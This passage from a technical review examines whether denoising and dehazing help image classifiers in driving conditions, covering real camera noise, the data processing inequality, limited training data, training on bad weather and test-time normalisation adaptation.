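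The comparison puts DnCNN and Restormer at a disadvantage, since developers can train both on many noise levels. Zhang and colleagues trained a "blind" version of DnCNN for unknown noise levels, and it still outperformed BM3D. Wu and colleagues trained blind versions of their denoisers, which worked well up to σ = 50. At σ = 90, one scored only 19.4 dB, against 26.5 dB for the version trained at that level, probably because the blind training did not include noise that strong.

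A denoiser's design can further extend the range of noise levels it handles. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) describes a network whose filters add no constants, so doubling every input value doubles every output value. The network therefore processes strong noise as a scaled-up version of weak noise. It was trained on noise levels up to about σ = 64 but still reached 22.8 dB at σ = 150.

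A denoiser tends to smooth away real detail when the noise is weaker than it is set for, and it leaves grain when the noise is stronger. *Beyond Fixed Inference* (2026) lists oversmoothing, lost detail and visible artefacts among the results of such mismatches. Lost detail is probably worse for a classifier than a little leftover grain. Noise at σ = 15 lowered AlexNet's accuracy by only 1.4 points, but a filter that closes the gap in a 0 completely removes the evidence that identifies the digit.

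How well a denoiser works also depends on what the image shows. Remez and colleagues fine-tuned denoisers for six kinds of image, including streets and faces, and each gained up to 0.4 dB in PSNR on the kind it was tuned for. On a photograph of a face, the street denoiser made edges too sharp and was biased towards horizontal and vertical ones. A denoiser tuned to streets might therefore help with buildings and road markings but distort a pedestrian's outline.

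### Noise from real cameras

Real camera noise differs from added Gaussian noise in ways that affect averaging. It is stronger in bright areas than in dark ones, so a single setting of h or σ is wrong for much of the picture. In-camera processing also spreads each error over neighbouring pixels. If every block of four pixels shares one error, averaging 16 pixels only halves the noise instead of cutting it to a quarter. A pixel's value also cannot fall below zero, so errors in black areas can only make them brighter. With Gaussian noise of σ = 20, a black surface averages about 8 instead of 0, and averaging more pixels does not correct this.

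Plötz and Roth (2017) tested denoisers on real noise in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*. They photographed 50 scenes twice with four consumer cameras, once with high gain and a short exposure and once with low gain and a long exposure. The second picture is almost free of noise, so it shows what a denoiser should produce. On finished colour pictures, TNRD scored 29.92 dB, slightly below the 29.98 dB of the untouched noisy pictures. BM3D scored 34.61 dB and beat most of the newer methods, including several that had outperformed it on synthetic noise.

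Denoising worked better before the camera processed the image. When Plötz and Roth applied BM3D to the raw data and then converted the result to a colour picture, the score rose to 37.86 dB. However, a denoiser for raw data has to suit the sensor, so a carmaker that changed its camera supplier might need to retrain it. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) treats raw denoising as one of the most camera-specific steps and describes a more general denoiser trained partly on simulated noise from other cameras.

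Real noise is also usually weaker than the noise in most tests. Plötz and Roth found an average σ of about 2.7 in the raw data, whereas most denoising tests start at 10. Conversion to a colour picture amplifies the noise, but 29.98 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 8, which is still only about half of the lightest noise in the tests by Wu and colleagues. That lightest noise lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for AlexNet and 3.8 for VGG-16, so a denoiser may have little accuracy to restore in ordinary light. The gains of 10 or 20 points apply to much stronger noise, such as a camera might produce in a very dark street.

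Researchers have tried two ways to close the gap between synthetic and real noise. *Generating Training Data for Denoising Real RGB Images via Camera Pipeline Simulation* (2019) passes artificial noise through a simulated camera so that the denoiser trains on realistic blotches. *Poisson2Gaussian* (2026) keeps the denoiser unchanged and converts real noise into independent Gaussian noise before denoising. *Transforming Noise Distributions with Histogram Matching* (2025) notes that networks trained on real noise without clean examples struggle with synthetic noise.

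### Recognition results from 2025 and 2026

Tests with traffic signs show what happens when a denoiser meets a problem other than noise. In *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation*, Kaur, Karmakar and Imran (2026) applied simple filters to degraded signs from the CURE-TSR collection. These are the accuracies in percent of a small neural network:

| Degradation | No filter | Median filter | Gaussian filter |
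|---|---|---|---|
| Lens blur | 86.9 | 73.3 | 70.3 |
| Dirty lens | 94.2 | 85.3 | 80.4 |
| Rain | 92.6 | 79.5 | 74.9 |
| Shadow | 95.0 | 87.8 | 83.3 |
| Darkness | 95.6 | 84.8 | 1.9 |

The median filter lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 points in every row of the table. It did help with salt-and-pepper noise, which it is designed to remove, raising accuracy on a collection of household objects from 81.8% to 84.0%. Some of the results look unreliable. Accuracy on snowy signs was 0.7% without a filter, far below random guessing among 14 types, and the paper describes training on seven types of sign and testing on the other seven, but a classifier could not identify types it was never trained on. The losses in the table are still plausible, because blurring a picture that has little noise removes detail for no benefit.

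*ProvRain* (2025) reports that a small denoiser made vehicle detection more stable in rain at night. Without it, the detector often mistook reflections and rain streaks for car lights. The denoiser was trained for such images and kept them sharper than the general-purpose networks SwinIR and Restormer did. These results are for detection rather than classification, and the denoiser removed rain as well as noise.

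Raw driving photographs can involve the same trade-off between noise and detail even without a denoiser, because shrinking a picture merges neighbouring pixels, which changes its noise and discards detail. Pais and colleagues report that the developers of AODRaw, a collection of raw photographs with many traffic scenes, got their best overall detection scores after training on shrunken pictures. Full-resolution slices worked better for small objects in difficult conditions. Objects also appear larger in the slices, so noise explains only part of the difference.

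Restoration designed for human viewers can fail to help recognition on real video. In *Restore What Matters*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied long-range face recognition, where air turbulence does more damage than noise. A separately trained restoration network lowered the average of three recognition scores by 0.07 percentage points. When they trained restoration and recognition together and restored only the videos that needed it, the average rose by 1.0 point over no restoration. Their system skipped about 70% of the videos that were already clean. A car could similarly skip denoising on daytime images to avoid needless smoothing.

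Other recent methods also train restoration for the recognition task. *Noise-Free One-Step LoRA for Task-Driven Image Restoration with Diffusion Priors* (2026) reports 69.3% classification accuracy with a one-step diffusion model that runs in 0.22 seconds, against 67.2% for the best earlier method. *TaskTok* (2026) gains 4.6 points over the same earlier method on another set of mixed degradations. Both results compare one restorer with another, so they do not show whether a classifier trained on the degraded images would do as well.

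A denoiser can also help when it is used only during training, not in the car. *Ditch the Denoiser* (2025) trained the image network DINOv2 first on denoised images and then on noisy ones, so that it could handle noisy images without a denoiser. In a test with very strong noise (σ = 100), this gave better accuracy than training on noisy images throughout.

### Why denoising looks steadier than dehazing

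Denoising raised accuracy in 35 of the 36 combinations of classifier, denoiser and noise level that Wu and colleagues tested, whereas dehazing raised VGG-16's accuracy in only 17 of the 24 combinations that Hassan and colleagues tested. The comparison is biased towards denoising, because in most of the 36 combinations the denoiser was given the noise level or had been trained for it. Denoising is much less consistent without that advantage, as shown by the failures of TNRD on real photographs and of simple filters on traffic signs.

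Some of the difference probably comes from the problems themselves. For uniform Gaussian noise, a denoiser needs only one number, σ, while a dehazer has to estimate the airlight and a separate transmission for every pixel. A slightly wrong σ leaves some grain or smooths the image too much, but underestimating the transmission can turn a white van dark grey.

Denoising also improves the ratio of contrast to noise, as the 3-by-3 average did for the strokes of the 0, because neighbouring pixels contain repeated measurements of the same surface. Inverting the haze equation multiplies contrast and noise equally, so the ratio stays the same. A good denoiser therefore gives a classifier trained on clean pictures a more reliable signal. But a convolutional network can average neighbouring pixels with its own filters, so this advantage should shrink when the classifier has trained on noisy pictures.

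## The argument that restoration adds no information

Some researchers have argued that neither dehazing nor denoising should help a classifier, however good the restoration program is. The argument has three steps:

1. A program computes the restored picture from the degraded picture alone.
2. Processing a picture cannot increase the information it contains about the correct label.
3. Restoration therefore cannot make classification more accurate.

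The first step is true of ordinary dehazers and denoisers, and the second is a theorem, the data processing inequality. But the conclusion follows only for a classifier that already uses every degraded picture as well as possible, which no real classifier does.

### The data processing inequality

Information here means mutual information, which measures how much a picture x reduces uncertainty about its label y:

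I(x; y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

The sum runs over all pictures and labels, and the result is in bits. (This I is not the hazy picture I in the scattering model.) If a road has equally many 30 and 80 signs, a clear picture of a sign provides 1 bit, which is enough to tell whether it is a 30 or an 80, while a blank grey picture provides 0 bits.

Let z be the restored picture. The restorer sees only x, so z can depend on the label only through x. Statisticians call this a Markov chain and write it y → x → z. For every such chain,

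I(x; y) ≥ I(z; y)

*Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) makes this argument for computer vision. It uses the inequality to derive that "there is no benefit in pre-processing the data", but also discusses why some summaries of an image are useful anyway. Pei and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain their results with retrained classifiers.

Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) go further in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, claiming that restoration "has no use to improve the classification accuracy" if the engineer knows how the pictures were degraded. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) are more cautious in applying the inequality to medical images. In *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, they say that denoising cannot help an ideal observer but might help a weaker one.

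### What the theorem proves

Information and accuracy are different quantities, so the claim about accuracy needs its own proof. Liu and colleagues proved, for two classes, that the best possible classifier never has a lower error rate on restored pictures than on degraded ones. This classifier uses the exact probability of every label for each picture and always picks the most probable label.

Even the best possible classifier for a restorer's output cannot outperform the best possible classifier for the degraded pictures themselves. Running the restorer and then its classifier is one way to classify degraded pictures, and the best possible classifier for those pictures is by definition at least as good as any other way. This holds for any number of classes.

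An invented example shows what restoration can lose. Suppose that half the signs on a road are 30 signs and half are 80 signs, and that fog affects them as follows:

| Appearance in fog | 30 signs | 80 signs |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a 30 | 60% | 10% |
| Looks like an 80 | 10% | 60% |
| Unreadable | 30% | 30% |

The best classifier goes by appearance when the sign is readable and guesses when it isn't. It misclassifies 10% of the signs plus half of the unreadable 30%, or 25% in all. Suppose that a restorer turns every unreadable picture into a sharp picture of an 80 sign. A classifier that goes by appearance then misreads 40% of the signs that show 30 and 10% of those that show 80, which is again 25% on average.

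The error rate is the same, but the mutual information has dropped from 0.29 to 0.21 bits, because the restored picture no longer shows whether the original was readable. Liu and colleagues note that processing can lose information this way without affecting the classification error. The loss could still matter in a car, which might otherwise have slowed down for an unreadable sign.

Restoration can also lose information that the classifier needs. Li and colleagues simulated noisy medical scans, some with a faint spot added, and passed them through denoising networks. They found that denoising can remove information needed to detect the spot.

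### A classifier trained on clear pictures

The theorem compares two ideal classifiers, but engineers often have a classifier trained on clear images, which is far from ideal for hazy ones. Restoration can help this classifier by making hazy images more like its training images.

A very simple classifier might label each pixel of the example sign "digit" if its value is below 120 and "panel" otherwise. In clear air, the dark parts are at 40 and the light parts at 200, so the classifier is always right. At 50 m in fog with a visibility of 100 m, the values rise to 180 and 216, both above 120, so it labels every pixel "panel". Dehazing restores roughly the original values, and the classifier is right again.

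Dehazing added no information in this example. Moving the threshold from 120 to 198 would have worked just as well on the foggy picture, with or without camera noise. The gain came entirely from removing a mismatch, which retraining could also have done.

This is why the inequality does not conflict with the large gains that dehazing brings to classifiers trained on clear pictures. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer regard such gains as trivially expected.

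If engineers know how the pictures were degraded, Liu and colleagues recommend simulating that degradation, training a classifier on the results and skipping restoration. Otherwise, they recommend keeping a fixed classifier and training the restorer to reduce the classifier's errors. They also prove that no restorer can in general minimise the difference from the true clear picture, the unnaturalness of the result and the classification error all at once. This tradeoff may partly explain why PSNR predicted accuracy so poorly in tests of dehazers.

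*Classification-driven Single Image Dehazing* (2019) describes a system of this general kind, which trains a dehazer and a classifier together and penalises both poor restoration and wrong labels. The paper reports better classification accuracy. This is also consistent with the inequality, because the dehazer and the classifier together form one larger network that takes hazy pictures as input. Training can bring that network's accuracy closer to that of the best possible classifier for hazy pictures, but not above it.

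### Information that a real classifier can use

Retraining does not make a classifier ideal either, because every network has a limited number of layers and a limited ability to compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure of information that takes such limits into account. They start with a set V of allowed predictors. The usable information in x about y is the amount by which seeing x improves the best predictions that members of V can make:

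I_V(x → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | x)

H_V(y | x) is the lowest average value of −log(probability assigned to the correct label) that any predictor in the set V achieves with x as input, and H_V(y) is the lowest value without x. The usable information is the difference, H_V(y) − H_V(y | x). If V contains every possible predictor, this difference equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing x can increase the usable information.

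Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it contains as much information as the plain text. But a program that can only process ordinary language can extract almost no information from it until it is decrypted.

If the transmission t and the atmospheric light A are known, a hazy picture contains the same information as the clear one, apart from rounding. However, a network that works only on high-contrast pictures can use more of that information in the clear one. A large network can probably learn to handle haze itself, either by estimating t and A to undo it or by recognising low-contrast signs directly.

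Tests of restoration should therefore account for network size. A ten-layer dehazer followed by a 50-layer classifier is a 60-layer network, and some of its advantage over the classifier alone may come from the extra layers. Li and colleagues varied the depth of the network used to detect the faint spot to show that the benefit of denoising depends on the network that uses the denoised image.

### Too few training pictures

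Even a classifier of exactly the right form can be inaccurate if it has too few examples to learn from. This is a problem for the advice to skip restoration whenever the degradation is known. An engineer who knows how fog changes a picture can add a million versions of fog to photographs of 1,000 signs, but the classifier still won't learn what other signs look like.

Turgeman and Tirer examined this problem with a model simple enough to solve. Each "picture" is a list of d numbers. In one class the numbers are centred on a list μ, in the other they are centred on −μ, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every number. Both classes are equally common. The ease of telling them apart is

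S = ‖μ‖² / σ²

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. With σ = 1 and S = 2.25, each centre is 1.5 from zero, so the two centres are 3 apart.

The classifier averages its N training examples from each class and assigns a new picture to the class with the nearer average. If the averages were exactly right, this would be the best possible classifier, and its error rate would be Q(√S), where Q(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u. For S = 2.25, that is Q(1.5), or 6.7%, and no processing can bring the error below it.

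With a finite N, the averages are slightly off and the error rises to approximately

Q( √S / √[1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)] )

The processing step is a projection, a matrix **A** that turns the d numbers into a smaller number k. It satisfies two conditions:

**AA**ᵀ = identity matrix, ‖**A**μ‖ = ‖μ‖

The first condition ensures that the remaining numbers have the same independent noise as before, and the second keeps the class centres the same distance apart. The projection discards only directions in which the two classes do not differ, so it loses no information about the label. The error formula still applies, with k in place of d.

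Take d = 2,000, k = 1,000 and N = 500 examples per class. Without the projection, the expression under the large square root is

1 + (444.4 + 1)/500 + 0.001 = 1.892

so the error is Q(1.5/1.375) = Q(1.091), or 13.8%. With the projection it is

1 + (222.2 + 1)/500 + 0.0004 = 1.447

and the error is Q(1.5/1.203) = Q(1.247), or 10.6%. The processing has removed almost a quarter of the errors without adding any information.

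This is because the classifier has fewer numbers to estimate after the projection. The average squared distance between an estimated class centre and the true one is σ²d/N, which is 4 before the projection and 2 after it. The typical error in each centre therefore falls from about 2 to about 1.4, while the true centres remain 3 apart.

The gain disappears as the training set grows, because the formula divides every term containing d by N or N². These are the error rates for the same S, d and k with different numbers of examples:

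| Examples per class | Without projection (%) | With projection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.0 | 41.6 |
| 50 | 31.8 | 26.1 |
| 500 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

Both versions are close to guessing with five examples per class and have practically reached the lowest possible error with 50,000. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the projection lowers the approximate error for every finite N when the two classes have the same number of examples, and their simulations closely matched the formula.

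For large training sets, they also find that the gain is usually greater when one class has fewer examples than the other. If one class has a quarter as many examples as the other, the share of errors removed is about 25% larger than when the same total is split equally. Rare traffic signs might therefore benefit more than common ones, although the model has only two classes.

### Denoising with matched training data

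Turgeman and Tirer then tested real networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added Gaussian noise of the same strength to the training and test pictures, so there was no distribution shift for a denoiser to repair. One ResNet18 classifier trained on the noisy pictures and another on the same pictures after denoising by DnCNN. The table gives their error rates, averaged over six training runs, for the weaker of two noise levels (σ = 0.25):

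| Training pictures | Noisy (%) | Denoised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.12 | 63.32 |
| 5,000 | 60.43 | 49.79 |
| 10,000 | 46.15 | 42.43 |
| 15,000 | 42.14 | 39.74 |
| 35,000 | 35.77 | 33.83 |

Denoising lowered the error by 10.6 points with 5,000 training images, 3.7 points with 10,000, and 1.9 points with 35,000, the largest number tested. The standard deviation between runs at 35,000 was only about 0.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement there. A real network may not approach the best possible classifier as its training set grows, so some of the gain might remain even with far more images.

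With 10,000 labelled pictures and a denoiser, the error was about the same as with 15,000 and no denoiser. Even so, most of the error caused by noise remained. The same type of network had an error of about 10% when trained on clean pictures, so with 35,000 training pictures the denoiser removed less than a tenth of the error that noise had added.

The theory predicts that the largest relative gain from processing, across all training set sizes, is greater when the classes are easier to separate. In the CIFAR-10 test, denoising removed at most 18% of the errors at the weaker noise level and at most 14% at the stronger one (σ = 0.4). A likely reason is that strong noise makes many pictures ambiguous even for an ideal classifier, which leaves fewer errors that processing can remove.

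The table does not show that the denoiser had the advantage of training on 15,000 other unlabeled pictures, which the classifier for noisy pictures never saw. Turgeman and Tirer also trained a denoiser without clean pictures, using a formula that estimates its error from noisy pictures alone, and got similar results. The gain therefore does not require clean pictures, but it may depend on having more pictures.

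Their tests with encoders support the same conclusion. An encoder is a network that turns a picture into a short list of numbers, in this case 256, without restoring the picture. They trained one on unlabelled noisy pictures from a collection with 100 classes. With 5,000 labelled pictures, a small classifier that used the encoder's output had an error of 48.67%, compared with 80.03% for a ResNet-50 trained directly on the noisy pictures. With 50,000 labelled pictures, the errors were 36.62% and 40.07%, respectively.

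On CIFAR-10, too, encoding removed a larger share of the errors than denoising. The comparison is inexact because the encoder was a different kind of network from the denoiser and was trained on more unlabelled images. But an engineer with many unlabelled images and few labelled ones may do better to pretrain the classifier on the unlabelled images than to build a restorer.

### Knowledge from other pictures

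A restorer does bring knowledge of its own, because it has learned from thousands of clear pictures what roads and signs look like. A classifier with few training examples may lack that knowledge. In the two-class model, the projection has to preserve the direction of μ, and a program can learn this direction from unlabelled examples. The examples vary most along μ because the two classes lie at opposite ends of it.

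But the knowledge in a trained restorer is the same for every picture. After training, the restorer is a fixed program that turns a degraded picture into another picture, so the chain y → x → z still holds. Turgeman and Tirer make this point about their own denoiser. The best possible classifier already incorporates all general information about how signs look, so a restorer can't add any.

A restorer's general knowledge of road signs cannot tell it which sign is hidden in fog. Suppose that fog makes 30 and 80 speed-limit signs look like exactly the same grey disc, and that 70% of the signs are 80s and the rest are 30s. The restorer receives the same input for both signs, so its output cannot depend on which one is there. It may draw an 80 because it has learned that 80s are more common, but a classifier can learn to guess "80" from the foggy image directly. The lowest possible error rate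 is 30% with or without restoration.

If the restorer also receives other inputs, such as earlier video frames, laser scans or a map of speed limits, these could provide information about the sign that the degraded picture lacks. The inequality then applies to all the inputs together, and the restored picture may well contain more information than the single frame did. A distance estimate that a network computes from the same foggy picture does not count as an extra input, since it comes entirely from that picture.

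### Why the theory fits haze less well

Turgeman and Tirer's calculation does not show that dehazing helps when training data are scarce. Their projection reduces the noise that interferes with learning, whereas inverting the scattering model leaves the contrast-to-noise ratio unchanged. In their experiments with photographs, the only degradation was added Gaussian noise.

Dehazing might still also make learning easier by reducing how much an object's appearance varies. A sign's contrast and brightness change with its distance and the density of the fog, and a classifier trained on hazy images has to learn that all these versions have the same label. A perfect dehazer would make them look nearly the same, so the classifier might need fewer examples.

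However, the theory assumes that processing preserves the whole difference between the classes, and real dehazers are not perfect. If the projection in the worked example kept only 80% of the distance between the class centres, S would fall from 2.25 to 1.44. The error with 500 examples per class would then be 17.8%, compared with 13.8% without processing. More data would not repair this, because the floor would rise from 6.7% to 11.5%. A dehazer that smooths away the strokes of a digit could do similar harm, even to a classifier trained on its output.

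The results for haze are consistent with this concern. Pei and colleagues trained their classifiers on only 48 pictures per class. Processing might be expected to help with so little training data, yet dehazing both the training and test pictures brought no clear gain. Errors by the dehazers may have cancelled any benefit. The networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have had little general knowledge left to gain from a dehazer.

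A driving classifier may have too few foggy training images and also encounter fog unlike any of them. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that processing should help even more under such a distribution shift, but they did not test this. A dehazer trained on synthetic fog can also fail in unfamiliar fog, so its advantage there depends on how well it generalizes compared with the classifier.

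## Training or adapting the classifier instead

Engineers can adapt the classifier to bad weather instead of restoring the images it receives. They can train it on bad-weather images, adjust it during the drive or correct the signals between its layers. They can also keep the restorer but train it to improve classification. These approaches differ in their accuracy in bad and clear weather and in the computing they need in the car.

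### Real and simulated weather in training

Training on pictures of bad weather does not make the classifier slower to run, because the network stays the same size. It usually reduces accuracy in clear weather only slightly. For example, training Pei and colleagues' VGGNet-16 on light haze lowered its accuracy on clear pictures by less than 2 percentage points. The harder problem is finding suitable pictures, since real ones need labels and simulated ones may not look like real weather.

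*Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions* (Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues, 2024) compares real weather, simulated weather and restoration for object detection. The researchers trained YOLOv5 detectors to find vehicles and people in the American BDD100K pictures. One training set left out fog, rain and snow, and a second included the real examples in the dataset. Three others added about 1,000 synthetic pictures for each kind of weather, made with physical formulas, a generative network or style transfer, which gives one picture the look of another. The test pictures of fog, rain and snow were real and came from a different collection, DAWN. These are the mAP scores:

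| Training pictures | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bad weather | 0.482 | 0.519 | 0.506 | 0.487 |
| Real bad weather added | 0.484 | 0.523 | 0.474 | 0.509 |
| Formulas | 0.483 | 0.515 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| Generative network | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.495 | 0.488 |
| Style transfer | 0.480 | 0.521 | 0.512 | 0.498 |

Training on real weather gave the highest scores on clear, foggy and snowy pictures, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that it worked best. However, it beat training without bad weather by only 0.004 in fog and scored 0.032 lower in rain. Averaged over fog, rain and snow, training without bad weather scored 0.504, real weather 0.502 and style transfer 0.510. Each method's scores come from a single detector, and DAWN has only about 300 fog pictures, so chance could explain most of these differences.

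The training settings add to this doubt. The detectors in the table also trained with colour changes, blur and overlaid pictures, each applied only 1% of the time. When these changes were left out, the detector trained without bad weather scored 0.506 in fog and 0.478 in rain. Changes this rare seem unlikely to help more than thousands of synthetic weather pictures, so the scores probably vary by a point or two between training runs.

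The study doesn't show that training on fog is useless, because BDD100K contains only a little mild fog and the real-weather detector had little chance to learn about dense fog. The detectors in *FogDrive*, which trained on plenty of simulated fog, recovered most of the performance they had lost. The table also can't show how much fog reduces accuracy, because the clear test images came from yet another collection.

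Restoration did worse than any of the training methods. Gupta and colleagues tested 17 published restorers as preprocessing for a detector trained without bad weather, and 15 of them lowered its mAP. The best of six dehazers raised mAP in fog from 0.506 to 0.508, while the worst cut it to 0.273. All seven rain removers lowered mAP. The neural restorers kept their original weights, so they might have done better after training on similar driving images.

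### From one corruption to another

No training set covers every kind of weather and camera fault, so it matters whether training on one distortion helps a classifier handle another. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures grouped into 16 broad classes, such as car, truck and dog. They trained each version on one distortion, and it outperformed people on that distortion wherever they had human results to compare.

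Robustness to one kind of noise did not carry over to another. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to the chance level of 6.25% on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people. Networks trained on everything except one kind of noise reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it.

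The networks with mixed training did well on all eight distortions they were trained on. In their work on driving images, Liu and colleagues object that a network trained on many degradations learns an average of them and handles each one poorly. These results weaken that objection, but each training picture had only one distortion, and the mixed networks trained for twice as long as the specialised ones.

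Later studies found more transfer. Laugros and colleagues measured strong overlap among Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Differences in the test images may explain part of the disagreement, because Geirhos and colleagues converted theirs to greyscale and cut the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise.

Training on varied transformations also generalizes better than training on a single corruption. AugMix blends several random transformations of an image and trains the network to give consistent answers. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports that AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.3%, and that combining it with another method, DeepAugment, raised accuracy to 58.1%. The combination still misclassifies about 42% of the corrupted images, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50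 misclassifies about 24% of clean ones. Accuracy in fog could also have fallen, because these figures are averages over several types of corruption.

### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Fog usually lasts for many frames, so a car can collect unlabelled examples of it while driving. Schneider and colleagues use such examples to update the stored statistics in batch normalisation. The procedure has four steps:

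1. Take the latest n pictures.
2. Run them through the network and, at each normalisation layer, compute the mean μ_t and variance σ_t² of every channel.
3. Blend these with the stored values μ_s and σ_s²:

 μ = (Nμ_s + nμ_t)/(N + n)

 σ² = (Nσ_s² + nσ_t²)/(N + n)

4. Normalise the channel with μ and σ, and pass the result to the next layer.

The filters keep their weights. The stored values count as much as N new pictures, so N = 0 leaves them out and a very large N leaves the new pictures with almost no effect. In the earlier example, haze raised the mean of a brightness channel from 0.5 to 0.78. With N = 8 and eight hazy pictures, the network would use 0.64, which corrects half of the error.

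A small N follows the weather closely but makes the estimate depend on a few pictures. Schneider and colleagues derive bounds on the resulting error. For the mean alone, if μ_t and σ_t² stand for the true values in the new weather and the pictures are independent, the expected squared error is

[N²(μ_t − μ_s)² + nσ_t²] / (N + n)²

This is smallest when N = σ_t²/(μ_t − μ_s)², regardless of the number of new pictures. If fog shifts a channel's mean by a quarter of its standard deviation, the best N is 16, but if the shift is a full standard deviation, it is 1. The stored values should therefore get little weight in heavy fog. Since the size of the shift isn't known in advance, Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 pictures are available.

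The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, in percent, with different kinds of training. The method in the last column uses thousands of pictures with the same corruption and severity.

| Training | No adaptation | 8 pictures | Thousands of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 48.6 | 50.7 |
| ANT | 50.4 | 56.1 | 58.0 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 56.3 | 59.8 |
| DeepAugment | 52.6 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
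| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1 | 62.2 | 64.5 |

Eight images brought most of the gain, and even one helped the ordinary network when N was 16. Adaptation also improved the networks with robust training, so engineers can combine the two. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, where adapting on as few as 32 images raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%.

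Schneider and colleagues argue that these gains show the network's filters still pick up useful features in corrupted images. Rescaling the channels could not have restored accuracy if the corruption had destroyed those features. In the terms used for haze, the part of the accuracy drop that adaptation removes is mismatch loss.

Calculating the means and variances adds little computation, because the network processes the pictures anyway. But the label for one picture then depends on the pictures before it, so the same stop sign could receive different labels on two drives. This makes the classifier harder to test.

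### When the weather changes

Re-estimation works only if the incoming pictures share the same shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, adaptation reduced ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which treats each picture separately, had an error of 57.3% on the same mixture.

When a car leaves a fog bank, its classifier's statistics still come from foggy pictures. Schneider and colleagues adapted networks to corrupted pictures and tested them on clean ones, and the error rose with the distance between the adapted and original statistics. In clear weather, re-estimating the statistics from large batches was as accurate as using the stored values, but small batches did worse. A car therefore needs enough recent pictures to estimate the statistics, but not so many that they include the previous weather.

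This is harder with video because 32 frames at 30 frames per second cover about one second and show nearly the same street, while the benchmark used 32 different photographs. If the car spent that second behind a white truck, the brightness statistics would shift even on a clear day, and the network would correct for the truck as if it were haze.

Newer networks may also gain less from adaptation. Schneider and colleagues tested two networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. Adaptation changed the smaller network's mCE from 51.7% to 51.6% and worsened the larger one's from 45.7% to 47.3%. The method also needs batch normalisation layers, which many transformers do not have.

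A more extensive kind of adaptation retrains the whole network so that it produces similar features for clear and degraded pictures. Liu and colleagues tested three such methods on synthetic fog, using ten clear and ten foggy pictures from each of 1,000 classes. One of them, CGDM, raised ResNet-50's accuracy in the densest fog from 23.7% to 40.9%, but lowered it slightly in the mildest fog. Another, DAN-TransPar, lowered accuracy at every fog level on both networks tested. Such methods also need clear pictures from the same classes as the degraded ones, so someone has to know roughly what the foggy pictures show.

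### Repairing features instead of pixels

A program can also correct a picture after the network's first layers have processed it. Liu and colleagues do this using the consistent change that haze causes in the correlations between early channels. They call this regularity the Deep Channel Prior, which is unrelated to the dark channel prior used for dehazing. For two channels f_i and f_j, the correlation is

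G_ij = sum over all positions of f_i · f_j

A high value means that the two channels respond strongly in the same places.

The repair module has two parts. The first is a small network that changes the features of hazy pictures so that another network cannot distinguish them from those of clear ones, while keeping enough content for a third network to recover the original hazy features. The second part adjusts the result until its correlations G match those of clear pictures, with a penalty for changing the content. In a test on dark photographs, removing this penalty cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 54.2% to 48.9%.

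The classifier itself stays fixed, and the module needs only about 100 clear and 100 hazy pictures, which can show different scenes and have no labels. The table compares it with the best of six dehazers at three severities of ImageNet-C fog (accuracy in percent):

| Network | Severity | No repair | Best dehazer | Feature repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1 | 53.6 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 56.4 |
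| VGG-16 | 5 | 17.5 | 27.6 | 43.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 61.4 | 66.1 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 46.2 | 54.2 | 57.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 23.7 | 31.9 | 42.0 |

Feature repair performed best by a wide margin in dense fog, but a dehazer did slightly better for ResNet-50 in mild fog. Real haze was much harder. On hazy photographs collected by Pei and colleagues, feature repair raised VGG-16's accuracy from 49.6% to 51.2% and ResNet-50's from 42.8% to 52.2%. Both networks scored above 93% on clear pictures, so most of the drop remained. The best dehazer added less than one percentage point for either network.

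Training on labelled haze seems to recover much more. In the study by Pei and colleagues, it raised VGGNet-16's accuracy on the same collection by almost 19 points, although their clear-trained network started from a higher score. Liu and colleagues do not compare their module with this kind of training or with re-estimated normalisation. They argue that labelled bad-weather pictures are often unavailable, and that a method that needs 100 unlabelled pictures is attractive in those cases.

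The module added 20 to 30% to the running time of a YOLOv5 detector. It performed poorly when fog was combined with snow or spatter on the lens, and it does not suit pure transformers. Liu and colleagues give no scores for clear images with the module in place, so a car might need to switch it off in good weather.

### A parking classifier without a dehazer

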